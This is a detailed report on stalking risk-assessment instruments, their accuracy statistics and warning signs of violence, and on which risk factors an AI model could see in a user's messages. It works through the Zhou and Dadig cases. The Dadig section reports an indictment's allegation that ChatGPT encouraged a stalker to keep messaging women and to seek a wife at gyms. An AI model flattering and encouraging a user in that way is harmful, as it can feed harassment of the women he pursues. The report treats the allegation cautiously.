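| Foellmi and colleagues | SAM; 89 convicted people in New York | Average 2.5 years | Stalking, from several sources; 35% | Scores predicted stalking; overall ratings did not |
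| Shea and colleagues | SAM; 131 or 146 people at an Australian forensic service | Median about 6 years | Stalking in police records; 30% | AUC 0.76 for the continued stalking rating |
| Coupland and colleagues | SAM; 100 people at a Canadian forensic clinic | Median 13.5 years | Police investigation, charge or conviction; 45% | Composite score predicted stalking; overall ratings did not |

### A general violence tool did as well

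The Historical, Clinical, Risk Management-20 (HCR-20) is a structured professional judgement tool for violence of any kind. Ten of its items cover the person's history, such as earlier violence, five cover their present mental state, and five cover their future, including their plans and social support. Penney and colleagues used it on the same Toronto patients. The overall judgements made with it predicted stalking with an AUC of 0.72, almost identical to the AUCs of the two specialist instruments.

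There are reasons to be careful with this result. One psychiatrist completed all three instruments from the same annual reports, so an impression formed with one could easily have influenced the others. The psychiatrist had formal training in the HCR-20 and the SAM but not in the SRP. The HCR-20's definition of violence is broad enough to include stalking, and its judgement of "future violence" predicted stalking in these patients but did no better than chance at predicting other violence (AUC 0.49). The psychiatrist may therefore have been judging the danger of stalking on all three forms. With only 80 patients in the analysis, the margins of error run from about 0.6 to 0.85, which could hide a real difference between the instruments.

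When the parts of the instruments were analysed separately, patients' recent behaviour was a better guide to stalking than what they had done years before. The HCR-20's history items predicted other violence well (AUC 0.77) but were little better than chance for stalking (0.54). The SAM's ratings of recent stalking behaviour had an AUC of 0.71 for further stalking, compared with 0.45 for its ratings of earlier stalking behaviour.

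Other general measures, which depend more on criminal history and lasting traits, predicted stalking poorly. In the British Columbia study, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, an actuarial scale, was not significantly linked to stalking, and a checklist of psychopathic traits was significantly linked to it at only one of three time points. The SAM composite added useful information to both. Foellmi and colleagues found that people with higher psychopathy scores were less likely to stalk again.

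The HCR-20 may do well because half of it concerns the person's current state and future circumstances. A service that already uses it for psychotic patients might not gain much accuracy by switching to a stalking instrument. That may not hold for more typical stalkers, who more often target former partners, because only 14% of the Toronto cases involved a former partner. Penney and colleagues still expect the specialist instruments to be more helpful for planning treatment and supervision. The HCR-20 was not designed to identify a stalker's motive.

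### Whether two assessors agree

A judgement cannot be very accurate if it depends on who makes it. Researchers check this by having two people rate the same cases separately and calculating how closely their ratings agree. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means roughly the agreement expected by chance.

Assessors agree well on the type of stalker. In the Toronto study, two raters chose the same SRP type in all 12 cases they both examined, and McEwan and colleagues also report high agreement. Agreement on the risk judgements in the 2018 study ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. Assessors usually agree well on the SAM's individual factors too, but their agreement on its overall ratings varies more. Penney and colleagues cite earlier studies with values from 0.39 to 0.71 for those ratings, and obtained 0.76 and 0.79 in their own. We might expect more disagreement on overall ratings, because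 each assessor decides how much weight to give each fact.

The worst figure, 0.31, is for the SRP's violence judgement in the Toronto study. It comes from only 12 cases, and almost all the patients had a low rating, which distorts this kind of statistic. If one assessor rates all 12 people low and the other rates 11 low and one moderate, they agree on 92% of the cases. The statistic is still 0, because two people who rated nearly everyone low would agree that often by chance. The margin of error ran from 0 to 0.80, so the figure is very weak evidence about the SRP.

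The choice of statistic can also change how consistent the ratings appear. Coupland's thesis reports values of 0.50 to 0.57 for the SAM's overall ratings, described as fair agreement. The later article uses a different measure, chosen to avoid this distortion, and reports 0.71 to 0.76, described as substantial. For its predictions, the article used ratings that two or three researchers had agreed on, and a clinician working alone will probably be less consistent.

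### Much less evidence for the short tools

Researchers have tested the short tools for police far less. The main evaluation of the SASH is a 2017 study by Hehemann and colleagues of its use by the Dutch national police. The Stalking Risk Profile's *Development and evaluation of the Screening Assessment for Stalking and Harassment (SASH)* calls this the first validation study. One of the study's four authors, Troy McEwan, also helped to develop the SASH.

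That study concluded that the SASH can help officers recognise and prioritise stalking cases. The Victorian Law Reform Commission quoted no sensitivity or specificity for the tool when it called for more research. The Centre for Forensic Behavioural Science, which helped write the SASH, agreed that the tool needed further evaluation before police in Victoria used it. Experts told the commission that trained officers could screen cases "with a modicum of accuracy". Officers would need to know how accurate that screening is before treating a low result as reassurance.

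The S-DASH comes from a different kind of research, the survey of 1,565 victims by Sheridan and Roberts. A high level of fear was the factor most strongly associated with severe violence, which 136 of them had suffered. The researchers took this as a sign that victims are good at judging their own danger. But people who describe their fear after an attack may be more afraid because of it. Settling the matter would take a study that recorded victims' fear first and then tracked what happened to them.

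*Checklist to identify victims most at risk of stalker violence*, Charles Sturt University's announcement about the tool, reports that the developers also checked the questions against police files with known outcomes, and that British forces then tried the checklist for a year before it became national policy. The announcement calls the evaluation positive but gives no accuracy figures. It mentions data from 13,000 victims, many more than in the published analysis. British police guidance, *investigating stalking*, recommends using the SAM or the SRP after the 11 questions where appropriate, which is sensible because the checklist's error rates are so uncertain.

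### Are the false alarms really false?

Defenders of the instruments can argue that the published figures understate their accuracy, partly because many people who appear not to have stalked again may have done so without being charged. Of the 45 people who stalked again in the British Columbia study, 21 were only the subject of a police investigation. Counting only charges and convictions would have put the base rate at 24%, and those 21 people would have been recorded as correct predictions if they were rated low risk or as false alarms if they were rated high risk. Coupland and colleagues also cite a specialist police unit that issued formal warnings in 59% of its stalking cases and took no further action in 29%. Many other incidents never come to the attention of the police.

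Missing cases can also make an instrument look more accurate than it is. Probation officers probably watch people with high ratings more closely, so they discover more of what those people do. A low-risk person who sends the same messages may go unnoticed. If so, the high-risk group will seem to stalk more often partly because officers are checking on them. None of the studies can rule this out, and it is especially likely to affect those that rely on police charges.

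Accuracy is also hard to measure because a correct warning may prevent the event it warns of. Imagine that 100 people are judged to be at high risk of stalking again, and 50 of them would do so if nobody intervened. If treatment and supervision stop 20 of those 50, then 30 people will stalk again and 70 will look like false alarms, even though the assessor was right about 20 of the 70. Coupland and colleagues suggest that good management may have weakened the SAM's results in their sample, and the people in the New York study were receiving treatment designed to stop them from stalking.

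This is plausible, but nobody has shown how large the effect is. A Dutch study of 70 people at a forensic clinic, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Available Research Indicates*, found no link between psychological treatment and later stalking. Police received new reports about more than half of them within two years, and none of the risk factors tested predicted which ones. In Toronto, three-quarters of the patients with high ratings stalked again despite some of the closest supervision available. Unless studies measure how much treatment and control each person received, anyone could explain away a failed prediction by saying the intervention had worked.

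Prevention is also unlikely to account for most of the false alarms about violence in the 2026 study. Suppose that clinicians and probation officers prevented as many assaults as took place, so that 18 of the 113 people judged to be at moderate or high risk would have been violent without intervention. Even then, only 16% of the warnings would have been right, up from 8%. For half of them to be right, intervention would have had to prevent more than 45 assaults.

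The shortage of violent cases affects the other studies even more. Two of the 100 people in British Columbia caused or attempted serious physical harm while stalking again. Physical harm occurred in 5.3% of Shea's sample, too few cases to test whether the SAM predicts it. In the New York study the figure was 11%, but assessors had rated only 1% of the people as high risk for serious harm, and the SAM scores did not predict violence. The Victorian Law Reform Commission repeats an objection that low base rates make accurate measurement impossible in stalking. This seems too strong for repeated stalking, since between a quarter and a half of the people in these studies did it again, but the objection is much harder to answer for violence.

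*The Predictive Validity of the Stalking Risk Profile in Everyday Practice* advises assessors to word a high judgement as a comparison with other stalkers, which gives the instruments another defence. Read this way, a high rating isn't proved wrong if the man never becomes violent, just as an insurer isn't proved wrong if a driver in a high-risk group has no accidents. The fair test is whether people with high ratings do worse as a group, and in most of the studies they did.

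The defence accurately describes the judgement, but a court or probation service still has to act on individuals. If it restricts everyone rated moderate or high, the number of people restricted who would have done no harm is the same whatever the rating was meant to mean.

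## Which signs show that stalking may turn violent?

Stalkers are more likely to be violent if they have made explicit threats or if the target is a former partner. These two facts help identify who might be dangerous, but are of little use in predicting when. To judge the timing, assessors look for behaviour that has recently begun. But much of the research on such signs concerns terrorists and mass attackers rather than stalkers.

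### Lasting factors and current change

Some risk factors stay the same over time, such as a conviction for assault, a past relationship with the target and the age at which the person first offended. Others can change, including anger, drinking, symptoms of mental illness and what the person is currently doing to the target.

Only changing factors can show escalation. For example, a man with a 2019 conviction for assault might send one letter in January and wait outside the target's house every evening in June. The conviction is a reason for concern in both months, but the change in his conduct shows that the situation has become worse. The yearly re-ratings by Penney and colleagues suggest that such changes are informative.

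Some facts belong to both groups. A threat is a change when someone makes it, and later it is part of that person's history. An assessor therefore needs to know when each event happened, as well as whether it happened.

### Which stalkers had been violent

*Risk Factors for Violence in Stalking Perpetration* (Churcher and Nesca, 2013) is the broadest summary and combines 25 datasets on 5,114 stalkers and victims. About 35% of the stalkers had been violent. That is far more than the roughly 4% whom police charged with stalking violence in the Melbourne clinic study, mainly because most of the combined studies counted any assault during the stalking, including minor ones that never led to a charge.

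Churcher and Nesca report the strength of each link as a correlation from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link. The last two columns of the table below convert these correlations into percentages, assuming that 35% of stalkers are violent and that half of all stalkers have the factor in question.

| Factor | Correlation with violence | Violent, if factor present | Violent, if factor absent |
|---|---|---|---|
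| Target is a former partner | 0.36 | 52% | 18% |
| Threats | 0.32 | 50% | 20% |
| Earlier violence | 0.19 | 44% | 26% |
| Criminal record | 0.19 | 44% | 26% |
| Substance abuse | 0.18 | 44% | 26% |
| Male stalker | 0.14 | 42% | 28% |
| Personality disorder | 0.12 | 41% | 29% |
| Psychosis | −0.13 | 29% | 41% |

The strongest factor is a past relationship with the target. It can justify taking a case seriously from the start, but because it does not change, it cannot show that an attack is getting closer.

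Threats are more useful for that purpose because they are made at a particular time. Churcher and Nesca cite research in which between a fifth and a half of threatened victims were later assaulted. *Assessing and Managing the Risks in the Stalking Situation* distinguishes threats meant to control the target through fear from outbursts of anger, but adds that nobody knows how to tell empty threats from those that precede an assault. It advises taking every threat seriously, partly because a threat is distressing even if the stalker never acts on it.

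The results behind these averages varied widely between studies. The correlation with violence ranged from 0.12 to 0.73 for threats and from 0.15 to 0.81 for former partners. Many of the studies compared people who had already been violent with people who had not, so a threat made during an assault could count as a sign of that assault.

McEwan, Mullen and colleagues (2009), in *Violence in stalking situations*, tried to approximate a real forecast by using the records of 211 stalkers to imitate a study that follows people forward in time. They analysed rejected former partners separately from other stalkers. Among the former partners, the best predictors of violence were earlier violence, threats and having a job, which together gave an AUC of 0.75. Among the others, the best predictors were earlier violence, being under 30 and using drugs or alcohol at the time of the stalking (AUC 0.80).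 The researchers appear to have calculated the AUCs on the same people they used to choose the predictors, so the AUCs would probably be lower in a new group.

Earlier violence helped predict violence in both groups, but threats were among the best predictors only for former partners, and substance use only for other stalkers. This supports the SRP's practice of choosing some risk factors based on the stalker's motive.

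Psychosis and approaches in person were less useful signs in the 2009 study. The result for psychosis agrees with the negative correlation in the table, but Churcher and Nesca warn that patients differ in important ways that the average doesn't show. A man with schizophrenia who believes that the target must die to prevent the end of the world is plainly more dangerous than one who believes that the target knows the meaning of life.

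### Serious violence may have different signs

Most assaults by stalkers cause bruises or scratches, so research on "violence" is mainly about minor violence. In *Stalking and Serious Violence*, James and Farnham (2003) asked whether the same signs apply to serious violence. They studied 85 stalkers assessed by a forensic service in north London. Twenty-seven had committed serious violence, including seven who had killed someone and five who had attempted murder.

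Going to the target's home was one of the clearest signs. Stalkers who had done this earlier, or tried to get in, were about four and a half times as likely to have committed serious violence. This is compatible with the 2009 finding about approaches, because 95% of the London stalkers had followed, approached or visited their targets in some way. Behaviour that common can't distinguish the dangerous stalkers from the rest, but a visit to the home is more specific.

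Stalkers who were former partners of their victims and those with major depression were each about three times as likely as other stalkers to have been seriously violent. Violence against people or property earlier in the stalking roughly doubled the risk. Threats were only weakly linked to serious violence.

Other results were unexpected. Substance abuse and past convictions for violence had no significant link with serious violence. People with any criminal record were about half as likely as those without one to have committed serious violence, and people with jobs were more likely to have committed it than people without jobs. James and Farnham suggest that minor violence is often a habit among people with chaotic lives, while the gravest attacks are sudden and committed by people who had seemed settled. McEwan and colleagues found a link between employment and violence among former partners,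 which fits this idea.

How people entered the sample could also explain some of the pattern. A man with a steady job and no record may see a forensic psychiatrist only after doing something terrible, while a court might send a man with a long record for assessment after a minor incident. Comparing the two would make a clean record look like a warning sign. The numbers are also small, particularly for the seven killers. Even so, a clean record and a job are poor grounds for assuming that a stalker is safe.

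Bendlin and Sheridan (2019), in *Risk Factors for Severe Violence in Intimate Partner Stalking Situations*, studied the severity of violence in 369 Australian police reports involving current or former partners. They report odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high when a factor is present as when it is absent.

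The odds of severe violence were 2.53 times as high if the partner had injured the same target before. They were 2.03 times as high if she expected him to injure her, 1.88 times as high if he was excessively jealous and 1.82 times as high if he had previously strangled her or tried to. Threats, alcohol, drugs, mental health problems and the target's general level of fear were not significantly linked to severity.

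In Bendlin and Sheridan's study, the odds of severe violence were about half as high if the couple had separated. A man who still lives with his target has more opportunities to hit her. This result is compatible with the finding that former partners are the most dangerous stalkers, because the studies behind that finding compared former partners with acquaintances and strangers, while Bendlin and Sheridan compared separated couples with couples who were still together.

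An earlier domestic violence report was also associated with lower odds of severe violence, even though earlier injury was associated with higher odds. Bendlin and Sheridan suggest that violence towards the current target matters more than a general history of violence. The two factors also overlap heavily, which can produce odd results when a statistical model includes both. Officers had filled in the forms from what they heard and saw, without asking about every item. The police had also deliberately picked 200 of the original reports to obtain more violent cases, so the study can indicate which factors are associated with severe violence but not how common it is.

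### Killings that follow stalking

Bendlin and Sheridan also cite an American study by McFarlane and colleagues (1999), in which stalking had preceded 76% of 141 killings of women. An assessor can't use this figure to estimate how likely a stalker is to kill, because it is a percentage of killings, not of stalkers.

Suppose that 100,000 women are stalked in a year and that 20 women are killed, 15 of whom had been stalked. Stalking would have preceded three-quarters of the killings, but 99,985 of the stalked women would not have been killed. These figures are invented, but *Assessing and Managing the Risks in the Stalking Situation* attributes the same pattern to stalking being common and homicide very rare. Studies of homicide can identify what to ask about, such as strangulation, which Bendlin and Sheridan report is associated with a sevenfold risk of being killed, but they can't show how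 many people with the same history never kill anyone.

### Why persistent stalkers may not be violent

A persistent stalker will not necessarily become violent. *Assessing and Managing the Risks in the Stalking Situation* describes people who stalk for many years as typically either intimacy seekers, who rarely assault anyone, or former partners who cannot let go of the relationship. But anger or humiliation can lead to an assault within days of a separation.

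Psychosis is associated with less violence in the combined studies, but Churcher and Nesca cite other research in which it was an important predictor of persistent stalking.

*Risk Factors for Stalking Persistence and Violence among Intimate Partner Stalkers* reports that persistence and violence have different correlates even among intimate partner stalkers. A wish to reconcile was one of the main correlates of persistence. The main correlates of violence were physical abuse during the relationship, threats, and an arrest for stalking, although the violence could easily have led to the arrest.

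James and Farnham found that seriously violent stalkers had been stalking for almost a year less, on average, than the others. They take this as a reason to intervene early. But an attack usually leads to an arrest, which ends the stalking, so the violence may have cut these episodes short. Either way, a target cannot assume that she is safe just because the stalking began recently.

### The eight warning behaviours

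Most of the factors so far help to sort stalkers into more and less violent groups. In 2012 the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy and colleagues instead proposed eight warning behaviours, which are patterns of current conduct that may show that the risk of planned violence is rising quickly.

Pathway behaviour is research, planning or preparation for an attack, such as finding out when the target will be alone and buying a knife. Fixation is an intense preoccupation with a person or cause. Identification means that the person models himself on earlier attackers, or sees himself as a soldier or warrior. Novel aggression is a first act of violence, separate from the planned attack, that the person commits to test whether he can carry it out. For example, someone who has never been violent might pick a fight with a stranger.

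An energy burst is an increase in the frequency or variety of activities related to the target, for example when someone goes from calling her ten times a week to fifty and also starts turning up at her office. Leakage means telling someone other than the target about an intention to be violent, while a direct threat is made to the target. Last resort behaviour is growing distress or desperation that leaves the person seeing no alternative to violence. The SASH includes a similar question about last-resort thinking.

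Some of these signs are hard to separate from stalking itself. Nearly every stalker is preoccupied with the target, so fixation is unlikely to distinguish a violent stalker from a non-violent one. An energy burst is close to what people usually mean by escalation.

### A test on people who had made threats

Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, tested all eight warning behaviours on 257 people from the general public. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. All the participants said they had made an explicit threat against a person, group or organisation between 2015 and 2020. The researchers excluded threats made moments before an attack because other warning signs would have had no time to appear.

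Just over half of the sample, 133 people or 51.8%, said that they had gone on to commit or attempt physical violence. The definition included pushing and spitting as well as homicide. These are the shares who reported each behaviour, calculated from the published counts:

| Warning behaviour | Violent people | Non-violent people |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | 68% | 19% |
| Fixation | 67% | 31% |
| Energy burst | 65% | 17% |
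| Novel aggression | 62% | 15% |
| Identification | 62% | 16% |
| Leakage | 61% | 14% |
| Last resort | 61% | 19% |
| Direct threat | 83% | 73% |

Violent people reported an average of 5.3 behaviours, compared with 2.1 for non-violent people. The behaviours tended to occur together, so Almond and colleagues looked for those that still helped to predict violence after accounting for the others. These were pathway behaviour (odds ratio 3.95), energy burst (3.49) and novel aggression (2.91). The margins of error were wide, from 1.9 to 8.3 for pathway behaviour, so the order of the three is uncertain. The other five added little once the model included these three, but they may still be useful.

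When a sign triples the odds of violence, the chance of violence rises less than threefold. If half of a group will be violent, the odds are 1 to 1, and tripling them raises the chance from 50% to 75%. If 4% will be violent, as in the Melbourne study, the odds are 1 to 24, and tripling them raises the chance to about 11%, so nearly nine in ten people who show the sign would not be violent.

Almond and colleagues recommend giving priority to people who show more of the behaviours, and their results support this. They also recommend assessing anyone who shows even one, if resources allow. In their sample, 73% of the non-violent people had made direct threats, so at least that proportion of them would be assessed.

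The study included only people who had made some kind of threat, so it could not compare them with people who had made none. The small difference in direct threats therefore does not show that threats are unimportant.

Relying on people's own accounts is a more serious problem. Participants answered a single question about each behaviour, in some cases years later, and reported the violence in the same survey. Someone who remembers an assault may describe earlier conduct as preparation for it. Almond and colleagues accept that this could have inflated the links, and that some participants may have lied, perhaps for the $7.50 payment. They excluded 88 of the 345 people for giving inconsistent answers about whom they had threatened. Of the 257 who remained, 24 reported an actual or attempted homicide, surprisingly many for an online survey of the public.

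### Evidence from stalking and evidence from elsewhere

Almond and colleagues did not select people for stalking, and most earlier research on the eight warning behaviours has even less to do with stalking. Every school shooter in one study they cite had shown at least four of the behaviours. But studies that include only attackers cannot show how many people behave the same way and never attack.

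More informative studies compare terrorists who attacked with people who worried the authorities but did not attack. Almond and colleagues describe three such comparisons, and pathway behaviour and identification were more common among attackers in all three. Results were inconsistent for novel aggression and energy burst, two of the three strongest signs in Almond and colleagues' own survey. In one comparison, attackers were less likely to have made direct threats, perhaps because a threat warns the target and the police.

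Research on stalkers usually finds the reverse, which is a good reason not to apply results from one kind of violence to another. A terrorist who wants to surprise strangers has a reason to keep quiet, while a man who wants his former partner back may make threats because he wants her to hear them.

Of the eight signs, only direct threats have strong support from stalking cases, mainly as a sign of violence in general. A few others have indirect support. In James and Farnham's study, the seriously violent stalkers had used more kinds of stalking behaviour, which is loosely similar to an energy burst. Their visits to the target's home might have been part of a pathway to violence, and their depression might have accompanied last resort thinking, but nobody rated the stalkers for either sign. The evidence for identification, leakage and novel aggression comes from research on other kinds of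 violence.

The evidence from stalking cases is much better for a past relationship with the target, threats, and earlier violence, particularly towards the same person. There is also some evidence for visits to the home, jealousy and strangulation, but for each it comes mainly from a single study cited here. Substance use seems more strongly linked to minor violence than to serious violence.

The eight warning behaviours have another limitation in stalking cases. Almond and colleagues say threat assessment applies only to planned violence, because an unplanned attack gives no advance signals. But according to *Assessing and Managing the Risks in the Stalking Situation*, physical assaults by stalkers are usually spontaneous. A man who shows none of the warning behaviours may still hit his former partner on her doorstep when she refuses to talk to him.

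## Which risk factors could show up in a conversation?

An assistant could pick up many of the risk factors that concern a user's feelings, plans and recent behaviour if the user writes about them. It would usually miss the target's circumstances, the user's criminal record and whether the user really has a weapon. The factors that appear are also ambiguous, because people who are no danger to anyone write very similar things.

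### Thirteen factors and their innocent readings

The table below lists factors from the stalking instruments and the eight warning behaviours, with an invented message for each. "Directly" means the user states the factor. "By inference" means someone has to interpret the user's words or compare messages from different dates. "Mostly not" means the reliable evidence is in official records or in what other people know.

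| Factor | What a user might write | An innocent reading | Could an assistant see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past relationship with the target | "My girlfriend left me in March." | Ordinary heartbreak | Directly |
| Unwanted contact | "She blocked me, so I wrote from a new account." | They share a child, and something is urgent | Directly, if the user admits it |
| Threats to the target | "Make this text scarier." | Dialogue for a crime novel | Directly, if the user drafts or reports one |
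| Fixation | "I've thought about nothing else for two months." | Grief | By inference, from how often the subject returns |
| Anger and jealousy | "She's laughing at me with that new guy." | Letting off steam | Directly, but how long it lasts only by inference |
| Pathway behaviour | "I'll be waiting by her car on Friday." | Returning her things, as they agreed | Directly if the user states a plan, otherwise by inference |
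| Energy burst | "I rang her forty times yesterday." | She had talked about suicide and stopped answering | By inference, from a comparison with earlier weeks |
| Last resort behaviour | "There's only one way left to end this." | A decision to move away or hire a lawyer | By inference |
| Leakage | "I'm going to kill him." | Exaggeration | The words directly, the intention by inference |
| Breach of a court order | "Does the order still apply if she texts me first?" | Trying to obey it | By inference |
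| Criminal record | "I've been inside for assault." | Someone in treatment discussing his past | Mostly not |
| Access to weapons | "I picked up a rifle today." | Hunting | Mostly not |
| Target's vulnerability | "She lives alone now." | Worry about a relative | Mostly not |

Even for factors the table marks "directly", the assistant has only the user's word. A factor the user never mentions is unknown, as an SRP assessor would mark it, not absent. A program that scored unmentioned factors as zero would rate a user who writes very little as safer than one who writes a lot, and it would mostly flag talkative people.

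The gaps matter more for judging the risk of violence than for judging whether stalking will continue. Recent stalking was the better predictor of further stalking in the Toronto study, so an assistant that knows only about the last two months may have much of the relevant evidence. The risk of violence is harder to judge without knowing about earlier violence, which a user may well not mention. The assistant also cannot rate the target's distress.

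An assistant with a saved history has one advantage over a clinician because every message is dated. A clinician has to ask a stalker when he started going to his target's office, and he may not answer honestly. Someone reading the saved messages could count how often a user mentions the same woman and find, for example, three mentions in the first week and forty in the fifth. But this count measures how much he talks about her, while an energy burst is a rise in activity directed at her. A lonely user who discovers that the assistant will answer at two in the morning could mention a woman just as often without ever contacting her.

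The table leaves out identification and novel aggression. A user who writes admiringly about a past attacker may be identifying with him, but students and crime enthusiasts also write at length about attackers. A user might mention a first fight with a stranger, but few people would connect it with a risk to a former partner.

### The Darren Zhou case

In May 2026, sheriff's deputies in Palm Beach County, Florida, arrested Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst at Goldman Sachs, after OpenAI reported his ChatGPT messages to the FBI. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today's reporting, gives the clearest account of the order of events.

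Zhou's 21-year-old girlfriend of six months left him in March, by phone because she was afraid of how he would react. He began telling ChatGPT about the breakup, her interests, the places she often went, his jealousy of other men around her and his hope of getting her back. His messages soon turned into threats to rape and kill her and then kill himself. "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month," he wrote, according to Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*, which draws on the Palm Beach Post. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), another Chinese account, reports that he also described a plan to wait for her with flowers in her gym's car park and draw a gun if she refused to take him back. By May he was threatening her family as well.

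News reports give the order of these messages but few exact dates, so the stages below are approximate.

| Stage | What Zhou did | Factors | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, at first | Wrote about the breakup and wanting her back | Past relationship | ChatGPT |
| Early messages | Described her interests and usual places, and his jealousy | Jealousy, possibly fixation | ChatGPT |
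| Soon afterwards | Wrote that he would rape and kill her, then kill himself | Leakage, last resort behaviour | ChatGPT |
| Between March and May | Described a plan to wait at her gym with a gun | Pathway behaviour, claimed access to weapons | ChatGPT |
| After the breakup, until May | Kept calling and texting after she blocked him, and threatened her | Unwanted contact, direct threats | Her phone, and partly ChatGPT |
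| By May | Threatened her relatives | Secondary targets, possible escalation | ChatGPT |

The first two stages would fit many unhappy people. Someone explaining a breakup could naturally mention the gym where his girlfriend trained, and wanting her back is not in itself a warning sign. A reader might even have been reassured that he had a job, although McEwan and colleagues linked employment to violence among former partners.

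By the third stage, a filter for explicit threats to kill could have caught these messages, so no specialist instrument was needed. The case therefore shows that many of the factors can appear in a conversation, but not that knowing them would have exposed the danger any earlier. We also know about this case because the company noticed the user. Users who did more but revealed less in conversation would not have made the news this way.

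An assessor would have been most useful between the second and third stages, when the question was whether Zhou was stalking the woman or was only jealous. Most of the evidence was on her phone. She had blocked him, and he was calling and texting her from numbers generated by apps. He had also repeatedly questioned her about a man's comment on one of her TikTok videos. Berrien reports that he once sent her a message containing only the name of her gym while she was inside it. Zhou told ChatGPT about some of his texts, including a threat to rape her that night, but it could not check whether he had sent them.

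Police could check Zhou's messages against evidence from the woman. Federal agents gave the sheriff's office two months of his messages in May, and deputies visited her to make sure she was safe. She told them he was erratic, jealous and controlling, and she had kept screenshots of what he sent her. According to 虎嗅网, investigators compared the screenshots with the chat logs before arresting him. The screenshots showed that the threats had reached her, which was not clear from the logs alone. A deputy who read the logs told the Palm Beach Post that they showed rehearsal and planning rather than "vague emotional outbursts".

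It is still unclear whether Zhou owned any guns. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that Zhou told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun. His lawyer later said that he owned no guns. The lawyer had an obvious reason to say so, and Zhou may have had reasons to exaggerate. If the lawyer was right, one of the most frightening details in the conversation was false, and no one could have discovered that by reading the messages carefully.

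In June, prosecutors charged Zhou with aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a mobile phone, which together carried up to 25 years in prison. He pleaded guilty to all three on August 13. The judge withheld a formal finding of guilt, so Zhou has no felony conviction. The judge put him on probation for eight years, the first two with an ankle monitor, and said he allowed the deal only because the woman had agreed to it. Zhou's lawyer called the events a "difficult mental health episode" and said his client was not a violent man.

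The plea establishes that Zhou stalked and threatened her, but because he was arrested, nobody will know whether he would have carried out the plan.

### Does telling an assistant count as leakage?

The people who developed the idea of leakage had human listeners in mind, such as a friend, colleague or classmate. 虎嗅网 reports that Zhou told ChatGPT in some messages that his former girlfriend did not know about the threats. Those threats were therefore not direct, and whether they were leakage depends on whether ChatGPT counts as a listener.

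Messages to an assistant could arguably count as leakage. Leakage is valuable because it reveals an intention that the target cannot see, and a person can reveal the same intention by typing to an assistant as by talking to a friend.

But telling a friend is riskier than telling an AI assistant. A friend may be horrified, try to talk the speaker out of it, warn the target or call the police. A man who tells a friend anyway may be boasting, asking to be stopped, or past caring about the consequences. A user who believes the conversation is private sees almost no risk, and may be doing something closer to writing a diary. People write a lot in diaries that they never intend to do, but also things they would hide from everyone they know. What someone tells an assistant could therefore be more honest than what he tells a friend, and also less likely to reflect a real intention.

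The usefulness of leakage as a warning sign depends on which effect is larger. Almond, Zamany and colleagues surveyed people who had made threats, and 61% of the violent participants and 14% of the non-violent ones reported leakage. If we apply those shares to a group in which 4% will become violent, about 15% of the people who leak will become violent. Now suppose, using invented figures, that talking to a machine is so easy that 84% of the violent people and 42% of the others leak. Leakage would then identify more of the dangerous people, but only about 8% of those who leak would become violent, because the share of harmless people who leak would have tripled.

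Research on human listeners cannot show which of these is closer to the truth. To find out, researchers would need the chat histories of people who attacked someone and of people who made threats to an assistant but did nothing. Until such a study exists, recording threats made to an assistant as a separate sign would be safer than applying the figures for leakage to them.

An assessor should also separate what a user intends to do from what they report having done. A user who writes "I'm going to frighten her" may not mean it. If the user writes "I sent her this last night" and pastes in a threat, they are reporting a direct threat to the target. The evidence linking direct threats to violence in stalking cases is much stronger than the evidence for stated intentions, and police can check the user's account against the target's phone.

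### Brett Dadig's many targets

Zhou's messages, as reported, concerned one woman and the people around her, whereas Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old podcaster from a suburb of Pittsburgh, pursued at least eleven women. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025), a grand jury indicted him on 14 counts involving women from Pennsylvania, Ohio, Florida, Iowa and New York. He met women at gyms, turned up uninvited at their homes and workplaces, published their names and locations, and tried to get some of them fired. On his podcast and social media, he talked about breaking jaws and fingers. When gyms banned him and people reported him to the police in one city, he moved to another.

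An assistant that watched for growing danger to one named person could easily miss this pattern. The user might mention each woman in a few messages and then stop, as if the problem had resolved itself. The warning sign would be that he keeps describing a new woman at a new gym who seemed interested and then, he says, turned against him. To make anything like the SRP's separate judgement about new targets, an assistant would need to remember earlier conversations and notice that he is now talking about a different woman.

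Dadig's case also shows how much can happen outside the chat. He violated protection orders that two of the women had obtained, and the indictment alleges that he put his hands around the neck of a woman he had followed to her car in Iowa. Both would matter a great deal to an assessor. The threats on his podcast were public, but an assistant would know of them only if he mentioned them.

The indictment presents ChatGPT as an influence on Dadig, according to Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says*. Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him to continue the podcast because the "haters" it attracted meant money. It also allegedly told him that he might meet his future wife at a gym, and that he should keep messaging women and going to places where the "wife type" gathers.

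His guilty plea does not confirm what ChatGPT wrote, because prosecutors could convict him of stalking without proving where he got his ideas. On March 19, 2026, he pleaded guilty to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and interstate threats. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026) reports that prosecutors told the court he travelled between states and used his phone and the internet between May and November 2025 with the intent to harass and intimidate. The announcement attributes its description of the chatbot's role to the indictment. In October 2026, a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

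The alleged replies also call for caution because several of them are Dadig's own retelling of what ChatGPT told him. His lawyer said at the plea hearing that Dadig has bipolar disorder and became manic in 2025, with compulsive travel, heavy spending and grandiose thinking, TribLive reported. A man in that state might repeat only the flattering parts of an answer. The indictment is worded cautiously, alleging that he "viewed" the responses as encouragement to continue. Telling someone who values fitness that they might meet a partner at a gym is also ordinary advice. It becomes dangerous when the user has already frightened several women at gyms, which an assistant may not know.

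### How a chatbot's agreement could change the risk

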